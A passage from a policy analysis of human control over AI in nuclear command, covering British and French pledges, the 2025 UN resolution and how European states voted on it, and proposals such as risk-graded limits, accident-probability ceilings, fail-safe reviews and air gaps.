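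In its reply in early 2024, the government repeated its promise of human political control but did not accept the ban. The ministry had reasons to avoid one. Saltini reports that official documents present AI as particularly valuable for nuclear-related intelligence and surveillance. The strategy containing the promise also predicts that new technologies will "compress decision times dramatically" and often demand responses at machine speed. The ministry evidently saw no conflict between political control and the use of much faster systems under that control.

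The wording did not change when a new government took office in July 2024. In 2025 a member of the Lords asked what research the Ministry of Defence had commissioned on high-risk AI in nuclear systems. According to UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, the minister, Lord Coaker, answered that research on the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way. He named no projects and repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word. The headline overstates his answer, because Coaker promised only that people would keep political control of the weapons. That promise is compatible with using AI in the systems that support the weapons.

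British submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, so a prime minister would not need to act on an alert before anyone had time to check it. Britain could therefore promise much more about human control over warning and advice with little military disadvantage.

Some people in Westminster wanted the government to do more. In its summary of a parliamentary forum held in March 2026, British Pugwash (2026), the British branch of an international scientists' movement for disarmament, suggested that Britain could support work to maintain human control over nuclear operations. It noted that Britain was chairing the P5 process, the regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon states.

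Questioners at the forum also raised Britain's purchase of F-35A aircraft, which can carry American nuclear bombs. The promise in Britain's 2022 strategy covers "our nuclear weapons", so it would not apply to those bombs. If a British pilot carried one, the American promise would apply to the decision to release the bomb from American custody, and the P3 paper would cover both governments.

### Whether vague promises help

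The best argument for the promises is that they have spread and in places become more binding. Britain made its promise alone in June 2022, and within four years seven nuclear-armed states had accepted some version of the principle. Vague wording made this easier, because China and Russia could join without accepting an American definition or describing their own systems. Congress made part of the principle national policy by statute. *Messages from Moscow* describes the Russian sentence as encouraging, partly because Brazil, the Non-Aligned Movement and the much smaller New Agenda Coalition had asked for action on the same subject, so the NPT conference might be able to agree on it.

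A public promise also gives people something to ask about. Coaker had to answer in parliament because a formula existed. Britain planned consultations on its draft report, France had held them before its 2022 report, and the United States organised a side event on its own report at the 2026 conference. Diplomats could use such meetings to ask whether "informing" includes early warning. An engineer inside a ministry who opposes an automatic function can also cite the commitment the government signed.

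Critics reply that none of this shows whether a state is keeping its word. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot readily see whether an officer understood an alert. A program that waits for approval today could also act without it after a software update. The French government's reticence about its procedures is typical and understandable. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found that human control had become prominent in diplomacy while national positions remained unclear. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

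The critics are right that the promises cannot be verified, but an unverifiable promise can still be credible if the state has its own reasons to keep it. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission, so the promise to keep the final decision human is believable but changes little. In warning and advice, however, commanders have strong reasons to want faster software, and an adversary cannot see how much checking they have given up for it. Most of the promises permit almost anything at these stages. The P3 text is the only one that clearly covers these stages and that a single person in the loop would not satisfy, but what it requires there depends on how each government privately interprets "critical".

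## How European governments divided at the United Nations in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution that asked governments that had promised human control of their nuclear weapons to accept wording drafted by others. Most of them had written their earlier promises themselves. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored the draft, dated 16 October. Ten more governments, including Ireland, joined later, according to the UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The First Committee, in which every UN member has a seat, deals with disarmament and votes on drafts before they reach the full Assembly.

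All six original sponsors belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans nuclear weapons and has no nuclear-armed members. Their resolution does not mention the treaty, and it would for now let states keep both their nuclear weapons and the AI in their command systems.

### What the Assembly asked for

In the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, which set out the action the Assembly asks for, it "demands" human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The demand covers systems with and without AI and applies to all nine nuclear-armed states, because the sponsors named none. It does not bind them, since resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

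In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet published a policy on the subject to affirm that humans will control and oversee any command system containing AI, and that no such system will "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It says their policies should also put this principle into practice. It asks them to tell relevant forums how they do so, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

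In the third paragraph, the UN General Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which governments could work out in disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums. In the fourth, it puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

The first paragraph covers more than the 2022 P3 promise, in which France, Britain and the United States committed to control only actions critical to informing and executing a decision. The Assembly demanded control over whole systems, with no exception for non-critical parts. Its demand therefore covers a program that routes orders around damaged links, because the program is part of a communications system, even if a defence ministry considers it non-critical.

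The demand might still be easier to meet than the P3 promise. Officers who supervise a warning system and can switch it off arguably have control and oversight of it, even if they approve none of its alerts individually. This arrangement, known as a human on the loop, could therefore be enough for a system that fuses satellite and radar data, but it is doubtful that it would satisfy the P3 promise.

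Automatic retaliation would fail the Assembly's test, because nobody would be overseeing the system when it launched. The second paragraph covers only systems that contain AI, so a Soviet-style launcher with fixed rules would violate only the first paragraph. Neither paragraph restricts the use of AI to search for another state's submarines or missile launchers.

### The committee vote

The First Committee almost certainly voted on 31 October, the date the UN Secretariat records. On 30 October Mexico's delegate said the committee would act the next morning, and France, Britain and the United States dated their explanation of their votes 31 October. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives the date as 6 November, but the committee voted on other drafts that day.

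The committee adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The extra vote against came from the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations. France, Britain and Russia were the only European countries to oppose it in both votes. The table gives the Secretariat's record of the European votes in the committee.

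| Vote on 31 October 2025 | In the EU and NATO | In the EU only | In NATO only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | None | Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Malta | None | Andorra, Liechtenstein, Moldova, San Marino, Switzerland |
| Abstained | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | None | Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Türkiye | Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Monaco, Serbia, Ukraine |
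| Against | France | None | United Kingdom | Russia |

Of the European Union's 27 members, the four outside NATO voted for the draft, France voted against, and the other 22 abstained. All 27 agreed on another nuclear question, a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. An EU delegate had spoken for all of them in support of the zone the day before, and they all then voted for it.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. Six voted against it in the committee, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the reasons for the resolution's limited effect. That divide describes the world as a whole better than Europe, where 34 states without nuclear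 weapons of their own abstained and only nine voted in favour. Within the EU, all the states outside NATO supported the text and none of the NATO members did.

### The reason France, Britain and the United States gave

France's representative explained the votes of France, the United Kingdom and the United States in a joint statement. It covered nine drafts, and only three of its sentences concerned this one. In *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments say that they could not support the draft, that it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and that they remain committed to human control.

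They used the P3 wording of 2022 for that commitment, including the phrase "all actions critical to". The Trump administration had therefore endorsed the full P3 promise by October 2025, although it left that phrase out of its own promise in May 2026.

The complaint about benefits is accurate. Two paragraphs of the preamble cover the dangers of AI, including distorted information, less time to respond, and false or misleading outputs. One paragraph covers the opportunities, but only in nuclear disarmament, where AI might help inspectors verify that states are keeping their commitments. The sponsors did not mention that AI might filter out false alarms, give a leader more time to think, or keep communications working during an attack.

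Adding the benefits that France said were missing from the preamble would not have changed what the Assembly asked states to do. Nothing in the operative paragraphs would have stopped France from pursuing those benefits. The demand for human control explicitly allows for systems that contain AI, so a government could use AI to analyse satellite data and still meet it.

Switzerland and Japan made much the same complaint without voting against the draft, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the 3 November session. Switzerland voted for the draft but said the sponsors could have done more to describe how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan said it had abstained because of the need to balance risks and opportunities. This complaint can explain why a government was reluctant to support the draft, but not why France voted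 against it while Japan abstained.

The committee also held separate votes on two paragraphs, and France, Britain and the United States opposed both. One was a preamble paragraph on technical flaws in AI. Their opposition to it is consistent with the reason they gave, and the paragraph has other problems. It suggests that automation bias affects training data and algorithm design, but automation bias is a tendency of the people who use a machine. Switzerland, which abstained on the paragraph, thought the sponsors had confused general digital risks, such as malfunction and intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI, and might have overstated the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident.

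The other vote was on a paragraph that would put the subject on the next session's agenda. The three governments voted against it too, although it does not concern the benefits of AI. The committee held no separate vote on the demand for human control or the request to publish policies, so the record does not show France's view of either.

### Other possible reasons

The three governments may have had reasons they did not give. Everything in this part is inference from the text and their other votes.

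**Disarmament language.** Three of the four operative paragraphs contain the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the preamble calls elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. France might dislike this language, but it joined a consensus on almost the same point at the 2010 NPT conference. In their 2025 joint statement, the three governments objected to references to the TPNW in four other drafts and criticised several drafts for misrepresenting the balance of NPT obligations. They made neither criticism of the AI draft, so this explanation is fairly weak.

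A request to publish policies that put human control into practice is awkward for France, whose government says it cannot be very open about its nuclear procedures. However, the sponsors allowed states to cite national security and limited the request to those that have "not yet done so". France could have said that it had complied in 2022. It would then have faced questions, possibly every year, about how it applies the principle of human control, and avoiding them would be a good reason to keep the subject off the agenda.

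**Control over whole systems.** If France had accepted the first paragraph, other governments could have judged its conduct by a demand that makes no exception for actions that are not critical. The P3 promise lets each government decide which actions are critical. The three governments responded to a demand about systems by repeating a promise about actions. This may be significant, but they did not say that the difference mattered to them.

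Dislike of UN discussions is a better explanation for the United States than for France or Britain. On 31 October France and Britain voted to create a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, while the United States opposed it because of its cost. On 1 December the United States also voted against two resolutions that the Assembly adopted, one on AI in the military domain and one on lethal autonomous weapons. The United Nations does not list France or Britain among the states that opposed them or abstained. The American delegate also asked for the annual nuclear resolutions to come up only every two or three years, to avoid repeating the same arguments.

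France and Britain thus opposed a UN text on AI only when it concerned nuclear command. Concern about publishing doctrine, the scope of the demand, or both explains that choice better than general hostility to UN disarmament work does. They may also have wanted to keep a common position with Washington before the 2026 NPT conference. A joint statement does not show which of the three governments insisted on voting no.

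Governments often reject a resolution whose main principle they accept, so the French and British votes against this one are compatible with their promise of human control. But both governments missed an easy opportunity to support a principle that they say they want other nuclear powers to adopt.

### The sponsors' case

Committee rules prevent sponsors from explaining their votes on their own drafts, so Mexico had to answer its critics in advance. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate says that consultations began in July, that the text reflects proposals from other governments, and that it would cost nothing and create no new process. The delegate also argues that the Assembly must start dealing with the risks because ignoring them could lead to catastrophe.

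The sponsors had already made concessions. Egypt voted for the draft but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland said the changes had improved the text's focus and balance, and Japan also welcomed them. Mexico's concessions probably won or kept some moderate support, but they did not win over any nuclear-armed state.

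Mexico's argument about cost and procedure did not address the complaint that the text neglected AI's benefits. The sponsors could have added a sentence on how AI might improve warning or make communications safer without weakening their demands. If France had still voted no, it would have had to give another reason.

Switzerland raised two more serious problems. It said the text did not address what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons or explain concretely how the follow-up should work. A government could therefore endorse "control and oversight" without knowing whether an officer must understand an alert, approve it or merely be able to switch the system off. The third paragraph calls for common understandings, but Mexico had promised that the resolution would create no new body to develop them.

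### Why NATO members abstained

Japan's stated reason, the balance between risks and opportunities, may also explain some European abstentions but is unlikely to explain all of them. Every NATO member except France, Britain and the United States abstained. The abstainers' votes on other nuclear subjects that day help show how they regarded the AI draft.

| Committee vote, 31 October 2025 | NATO members for | Abstaining | Against |
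|---|---|---|---|
| Faster action on nuclear disarmament commitments | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| UN expert group on verifying disarmament | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| Resolution on AI in nuclear command | 0 | 29 | 3 |
| Its paragraph on the next session's agenda | 2 | 27 | 3 |

The first draft in the table came from the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries that press for nuclear disarmament: Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. NATO's three nuclear-armed members complained that it blamed extended deterrence, the practice of using nuclear weapons to deter attacks on allies, for "hastening nuclear decision-making". All 32 NATO members voted against it. The 29 that abstained on the AI draft evidently found that draft less objectionable.

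A likely explanation is that these governments agreed with human control but did not want to vote against the allies whose nuclear weapons protect them. NATO calls itself a nuclear alliance, and most of its members take part in its nuclear planning. Voting in favour would have publicly separated these governments from the United States, Britain and France, while voting against would have been hard to defend at home because it could look like support for letting machines control nuclear weapons.

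Russia voted no, but Belarus, which depends on Russia for its security and says it hosts Russian nuclear weapons, also abstained. This fits the idea that states protected by a nuclear ally prefer to avoid taking sides.

Australia also relies on American nuclear protection, but it voted for the resolution and for both paragraphs put to separate votes. An alliance with the United States therefore does not force a government to abstain. NATO members may face more pressure because they plan nuclear operations together, or they may have found the text less satisfactory than Australia did. Their identical votes suggest, but do not prove, that they coordinated.

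Two NATO members, Belgium and Canada, voted for the paragraph putting the subject on the next agenda. By most public estimates, Belgium hosts American nuclear bombs, so its vote is a small sign that a host government can still want the UN to discuss how states control them. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, which public estimates also list as hosts, abstained on this paragraph as well.

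Neither NATO's general rules for AI nor the European Parliament's position on autonomous weapons defines what human control of nuclear command requires. The principles in NATO's 2021 AI strategy include reliability, traceability and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly, but none is specific to nuclear weapons. In 2018 the European Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons that lack human control over critical functions such as selecting and attacking targets. A system that reports a missile attack or advises a president does not select or attack targets, though it may influence whether the president orders a strike. The parliament also has no say in how member states vote at the UN.

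The vote took place four months before Macron announced forward deterrence. Of the nine partners France now names, Britain voted against the resolution and the other eight abstained. All nine now have a greater interest in how France controls its nuclear decisions, since they may join its exercises and receive its nuclear aircraft in a crisis. By abstaining in 2025, the eight neither endorsed nor rejected a public standard, which left them free to seek private assurances from Paris.

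### The treaty conferences and the 2026 Assembly

The resolution called for treaty meetings to work on human control. The next important one was the NPT conference, held from 27 April to 22 May 2026. France had promised to promote the P3 paper there, while Brazil, the Non-Aligned Movement and the New Agenda Coalition wanted action on AI in nuclear command. Ireland, a member of that coalition, was one of the European governments asking for more action.

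NPT conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so any party can block a text, whereas in the Assembly 118 governments could adopt one over French objections. A sentence on human control would have to be acceptable to France and Russia as well as to Ireland and Mexico, so it would probably be closer to the nuclear states' promises than to the Assembly's demand. The two previous conferences, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed final document.

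Accounts of the 2026 negotiations conflict over which governments opposed the language on AI and whether delegates weakened or removed it. The conference is therefore weaker evidence of national positions than the Assembly's recorded votes.

AI in nuclear command was due to return to the General Assembly's agenda that autumn. Governments could discuss it without adopting anything, and a sponsor would have to submit a new draft before they could adopt another resolution. It is unclear whether the session produced a second resolution or whether any European government changed its position.

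Supporters of the 2025 resolution also took the issue to the TPNW's first review conference, which met at the UN in New York and ended on 4 December 2026. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum before the conference warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to consider their options and defuse a crisis. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, was one of the speakers on AI. When the conference closed, the treaty's 75 parties called for nuclear weapons to remain under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

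Austria, Ireland and Malta are the only EU members that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting, so the call for human control came entirely from governments without nuclear weapons. It keeps the principle under discussion but puts little direct pressure on France or Britain, which both reject the treaty.

The sponsors of the AI resolution avoided much opposition by keeping the TPNW out of it. In the 2025 Assembly votes, 118 governments supported the AI resolution and nine opposed it, while 119 supported the annual resolution backing the treaty and 45 opposed it. European governments that firmly reject a nuclear ban were much less willing to vote against human control.

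France can also raise the subject in the P5 process, which it took over from Britain as chair in summer 2026. Four of the five members voted against the Assembly's resolution and China abstained, so France has little reason to start from that text. Britain and the United States already support its P3 wording. China and Russia have accepted human control in principle, but neither has adopted the P3's broader promise, which also covers the actions that inform a decision.

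## Proposals for making human control effective

A government could automate every step from satellite detection to the president's briefing, leave the president only a yes-or-no decision, and still truthfully say that a human was in the loop. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, uses a similar example to argue that existing promises do not go far enough. The president could check the system's recommendation only against information from that same system. Some proposals for correcting this limit what the software may do, while others aim to ensure that people have the means and the time to catch its errors.

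### Limits graded by risk

Saltini wants states to limit AI according to the danger of each use. That danger depends on the model's weaknesses, its job in or near the nuclear command system, and the human control and backup around it. An image-recognition model that nobody can interpret would be very risky in an early-warning system with no second check. The same model might be useful if engineers had largely solved its security problems and a separate system did the same job. The threshold she sets is that an AI failure must never end in catastrophe. In 2023 Saltini also called on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly on a moratorium on high-risk models, which would be identified with a scoring system. She singled out large language models as exceptionally risky.

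Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford University, has a checklist that a state could apply by itself. An application is less risky if:

- mistakes would cost little;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can compare it with a known truth;
- the rest of the system works without it;
- an independent safeguard can prevent the worst results of a failure.

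By these criteria, AI is well suited to searching the seabed off Brest for mines, because a diver can inspect whatever the software flags. It is poorly suited to ranking nuclear options for a president, because nobody can check a prediction of how a foreign leader will react.

Lin accepts that the criteria have no common scale, and suggests that an application makes more sense the more of them it meets. But counting them could mislead. For example, software that combines warning data resembles civilian air traffic systems and can run alongside older equipment, but those advantages hardly outweigh the harm a mistake could cause. Saltini's threshold avoids this problem by ruling out applications that could lead to catastrophe. Taken literally, however, it might exclude every warning program, because one can always imagine a false alarm leading to war. Officials would still have to decide how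 unlikely that outcome must be for a program to be acceptable.

Grading would take up a lot of expert time, and a ministry would lose some useful tools. More seriously, each ministry would grade its own software in secret, and one that wanted a program would be tempted to grade it leniently. Saltini also warns that systems outside nuclear command can influence nuclear decisions. A French scheme that covered only the nuclear chain would miss Arcadia, the army's battlefield software, even if Arcadia shaped what the president learned about a war.

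### A ceiling on the chance of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that states agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then set a measurable limit, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Each state could decide how to meet the limit. The idea comes from civil nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. The regulator illustrates this kind of rule with a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

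The limit would have to cover strikes a leader orders because of a false alarm, as well as launches nobody ordered. Otherwise a state could meet the limit while ignoring the danger of using AI for warning and advice.

A small yearly risk adds up. If a state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, its chance over 50 years is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If all nine nuclear-armed states ran the same risk independently, the chance of at least one accidental launch in 50 years would be about 4.4%. At the ceiling Saltini and Pan suggest, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

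No state could show that it met this ceiling just by pointing to a clean record. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if a system has run for *n* years without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its yearly failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A higher rate would have produced a failure in that time with a probability of more than 95%. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000,000, a state would need:

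3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30,000,000 system-years without a failure

The nuclear-armed states have roughly 500 years of combined experience without an accidental launch. Even if one treats all their systems as identical, that record only supports the claim that the rate of accidental launches is below about 0.6% a year, a limit 60,000 times the proposed ceiling. It is also little evidence about new software, and a major update would restart the count.

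Saltini and Pan therefore want analysts to break an accident into steps and estimate each one, as reactor engineers do. Their example begins with software that reports a threat that does not exist. Backup systems might correct the error, and officers might notice it when they check the original sensor data. One can add a third safeguard, a leader who refuses to fire on an unconfirmed warning. Suppose that the software invents a threat once a year, that the backup misses 1 in 100 of these errors, that officers miss 1 in 100 of the rest, and that the leader would act on 1 in 1,000 of the alarms that remain. The yearly risk is then:

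1 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000,000

These smaller numbers are much easier to test. By the rule of three, about 300 trials without a failure would support a miss rate of 1 in 100, and exercises could provide that many for the officers. The leader's figure would need about 3,000 trials. No president will take part in that many simulated alarms, or find them believable after the first few, so that figure would remain a guess. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human and organisational factors.

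Multiplying the failure rates also works only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 invented threats gets past all three safeguards because it appears during a severe crisis and the backup learned from the same flawed data. The yearly risk rises to about 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the ceiling. To show that the risk stays below the ceiling, analysts would have to show that such shared failures almost never happen, and they could not do that by counting past failures either.

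Redundancy has to come from safeguards that fail for different reasons, such as a radar and an infrared satellite, with separate teams analysing the data from each. Designers also have to remove paths to a mistaken launch whose likelihood nobody can measure. If warning software has no connection to the launch equipment, engineers need not estimate how often it would send an order by mistake. Similarly, a president whose submarines can retaliate the next day needs much less nerve to refuse to fire on an unconfirmed warning.

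A government that adopted a ceiling would have to admit that it tolerated some chance of starting a nuclear war by accident. Critics could also fairly say that a precise figure based on guesses would give false comfort. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself. The calculation seems more useful for finding weak safeguards than for certifying a system as safe.

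### Independent reviews and separated systems

Somebody outside the nuclear chain would have to check such estimates. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, recommends regular "fail-safe" reviews. In a fail-safe system, a part can break without causing a disaster. Reviewers would check that the safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use still work as technology changes.

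Only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. An independent commission completed the first review between 1990 and 1992, and its work appears to have led the US Navy to add coded locks to its Trident missiles later that decade. The Biden administration began a second review in 2022 and finished it shortly before leaving office. Congress required both reviews and assigned them to people who had access to classified information but did not belong to the nuclear forces. When Berghofer wrote in October 2025, the Trump administration had not commented publicly on the second review.

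France already has much of what is needed in *contrôle gouvernemental*, the system of checks under the prime minister. Berghofer praises France for publishing the division of responsibilities in its defence code and for reporting to parliament. The government last updated the system substantially in 2024, to address threats to information systems. French officials regard the arrangement as specific to their arsenal and tend to avoid the term "fail-safe". Britain has no equivalent public document. A secretive group in the Ministry of Defence appears to monitor weaknesses across the deterrent, and Berghofer wants the ministry to explain the group's work. An obvious place for a British review to start would be the Trident submarines, whose crews can reportedly still fire their missiles without a code from shore.

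A review is fairly cheap, needing perhaps a few dozen people with security clearance for a year or two. But a government can suppress the results, and the public would then not know whether the reviewers had found a serious fault or whether anyone had fixed it. A parliamentary committee that could read the secret version, and ask a year later what had changed, would reduce this problem. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes the related argument that leaders must demand a thorough examination of AI's risks across the whole decision process. Such an examination would need to include staff who handle conventional intelligence.

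The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, organised talks from January 2022 to December 2024 in which experts from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states discussed more specific safeguards. The main ideas appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). One is an "air gap" between the launch command and the systems for warning and advice, with no electronic link between them, so a person has to carry information across. Another is a second source of information wherever a state uses AI that works with probabilities. The framework also includes national audits, backup algorithms trained on different data, common testing standards, and a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems.

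An air gap is a strong defence against automatic launch but protects much less against bad advice, because a president who believes a false briefing can still act on it. A second source of information helps more, if it is separate from the first. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the American warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because the training tape that caused the alarm contained the data a real attack would produce. Two algorithms trained on different data would both have failed if they had received their input from that tape.

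These measures would cost money and add some delay, since staff would have to maintain separate systems and pass information between them by hand. France and Britain can tolerate the delay better than a state that plans to launch on warning. The framework's international parts, which include a new intergovernmental agency, are much less likely to succeed. The Future of Life Institute itself lists ten reasons why rivals may struggle to agree, including mistrust, secrecy and fear of losing an advantage.

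### What outsiders can verify

Past nuclear treaties mostly limited things that satellites could see, such as missile silos and submarines under construction. Lin argues that nothing similar is possible for AI, because its developers work indoors and an inspector learns little from looking at a computer. The inspector would need to read the code running on it, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

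Suppose France invited a Russian inspector to confirm that no AI ranks nuclear options for the president. The inspector could not tell whether the French had shown the right computer. A digital fingerprint could prove that a file was identical to one examined earlier, but the computer might be running a different file. If the program was a neural network, the inspector could learn very little from its billions of parameters about how it would behave in a crisis. Tests would cover only the situations the inspector thought of, and engineers could replace the program after the visit. France would also have good reason to refuse the inspection, because an inspector who learned how the program worked might learn how to deceive it.

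France and Britain could still provide weaker kinds of evidence:

- **Procedures.** A government can publish who must confirm an alert, who may reject it, and which officials check the others. This lets parliament find gaps, though it does not prove that anyone follows the rules under pressure.
- **Exercises.** Partners in forward deterrence can take part in French nuclear exercises. Organisers could plant a false alert or omit an important report, and allied observers could watch whether the staff noticed. The observers should choose the error and its timing, or the staff could rehearse.
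- **Doctrine.** A government can publish a rule against firing on warning data alone. Other states can compare it with the forces they see. France has hidden submarines and no missiles in silos, so it would have little reason to break such a rule.
- **Test methods.** Engineers can publish how they test a system, which kinds of errors they plant and what counts as a failure, while keeping the results secret. Outside specialists could then criticise the method.

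How much can be verified depends on who is checking. National reviewers with clearance can read the code, allies can watch people use the system, and an adversary has to judge mainly from the country's forces and doctrine. Lin's conclusion is right for a treaty between rivals, but it does not apply to a government's checks on its own systems.

### Bans on named functions

The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal, because no such system is thought to be in operation. Scharre and Depp proposed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that the United States seek agreements with other nuclear powers on AI in nuclear systems and on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. In 2023,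 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to deny funds for using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon.

A ban on autonomous nuclear delivery would be hard to draft. France's nuclear cruise missile steers itself after the pilot releases it, so the ban would have to distinguish missiles from drones. Su and colleagues say it might also need to cover every platform that can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons, to stop states from evading it by calling a drone conventional. Such a ban could affect the combat drone France plans as an escort for the Rafale, if that drone could carry a nuclear missile.

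Governments will most easily accept bans on functions they do not want. Such bans would still have some value, because they would make it harder for later governments to change course. A ban on using language models to estimate an enemy's intentions or rank nuclear options would address a more immediate danger, but it would be almost impossible to verify and might come late. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, as calling AI "now integral" to the command's mission. He was referring to analysing large data streams and did not say whether this included language models.

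A ban on all AI in nuclear command, which a House of Lords committee favoured, would rule out uses that strengthen human control. Lin suggests that AI could help confirm the identity of people entering nuclear sites, for example by the way they walk, and could flag warning signs in staff records for a human to review. Such tools could make unauthorised use of nuclear weapons less likely, though they would intrude on staff privacy.

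### Agreements between nuclear powers

Fayet recommended in 2023 that France support a P5 initiative combining a statement on keeping humans in the loop with strong crisis communications to prevent unintended escalation. She also wanted further declarations to clarify, at least among allies, what using AI in the nuclear domain means. Britain took over the P5 chair in September 2025 and France succeeded it in summer 2026, so France can now easily put both ideas on the agenda.

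A joint P5 statement would include Russia and China in the same text as the United States, Britain and France. But the precedent is discouraging, since Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the five leaders issued a joint statement on avoiding nuclear war on 3 January 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, warns that AI could become tied to other disputes in existing forums. Russia has repeatedly refused arms control talks, saying it cannot separate them from the war in Ukraine. A state might likewise refuse to discuss command systems unless it received unrelated security guarantees.

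Crisis channels are more practical because they can work without agreed definitions. Su and colleagues propose direct lines for incidents involving AI, modelled on the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a cyber link that the two governments agreed in 2013. France and Britain have had their own direct links to Moscow since the 1960s, and each signed an agreement with the Soviet Union in the 1970s on preventing accidental nuclear war. France and Britain could propose adding warning software malfunctions to the events that both sides report.

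A hotline helps only if someone doubts the alarm enough to use it. The person who answers would deny an attack whether or not one was under way, so the call is more useful if it gives the caller something to check, such as the time and place of a satellite launch that the software may have mistaken for a missile.

Limits on nuclear command software would not stop states from using AI to hunt each other's submarines and mobile launchers. Su and colleagues propose rules of conduct inspired by the American–Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and of 1989 on dangerous military activities. They cite a test in December 2023 in which Australia, Britain and the United States used AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines. States could agree on how close an uncrewed vessel may come to another navy's submarine, or agree to avoid certain tests during a crisis. But a navy cannot promise to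 keep away from a submarine it has not located, and it will not reveal where its own submarines are. Rules for known places, such as the approaches to a submarine base, look more realistic. Lin doubts that rivals would give up any AI that helps them find nuclear forces, and advises states not to rely on such agreements for their safety.

### No-first-use and lower alert levels

Leaders are more likely to catch an error if they have longer to look for it. Lin points out that a state without missiles in silos would have less need to fire on warning, so false alarms would endanger it less. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo missiles. France and Britain have submarines that can wait to fire, so either would lose little by declaring that it would never launch a ballistic missile on warning data alone.

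Lower alert levels have a serious drawback for other states. In a crisis, governments might rush to ready their weapons again, and each could mistake the other's preparations for an attack. Weapons that take hours to prepare might also be tempting targets. Su and colleagues think the danger of launching on AI-generated warnings could give states a reason to negotiate, but they find that states have become less willing to give up launch-on-warning postures.

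Fayet notes that the stability benefits of promising never to use nuclear weapons first are debatable. The promise would not restrain a leader who believed a false alarm, but it might affect how an adversary interprets its own alarms. Russian officers who believed that France would never strike first would have more reason to doubt an alarm that showed French missiles.

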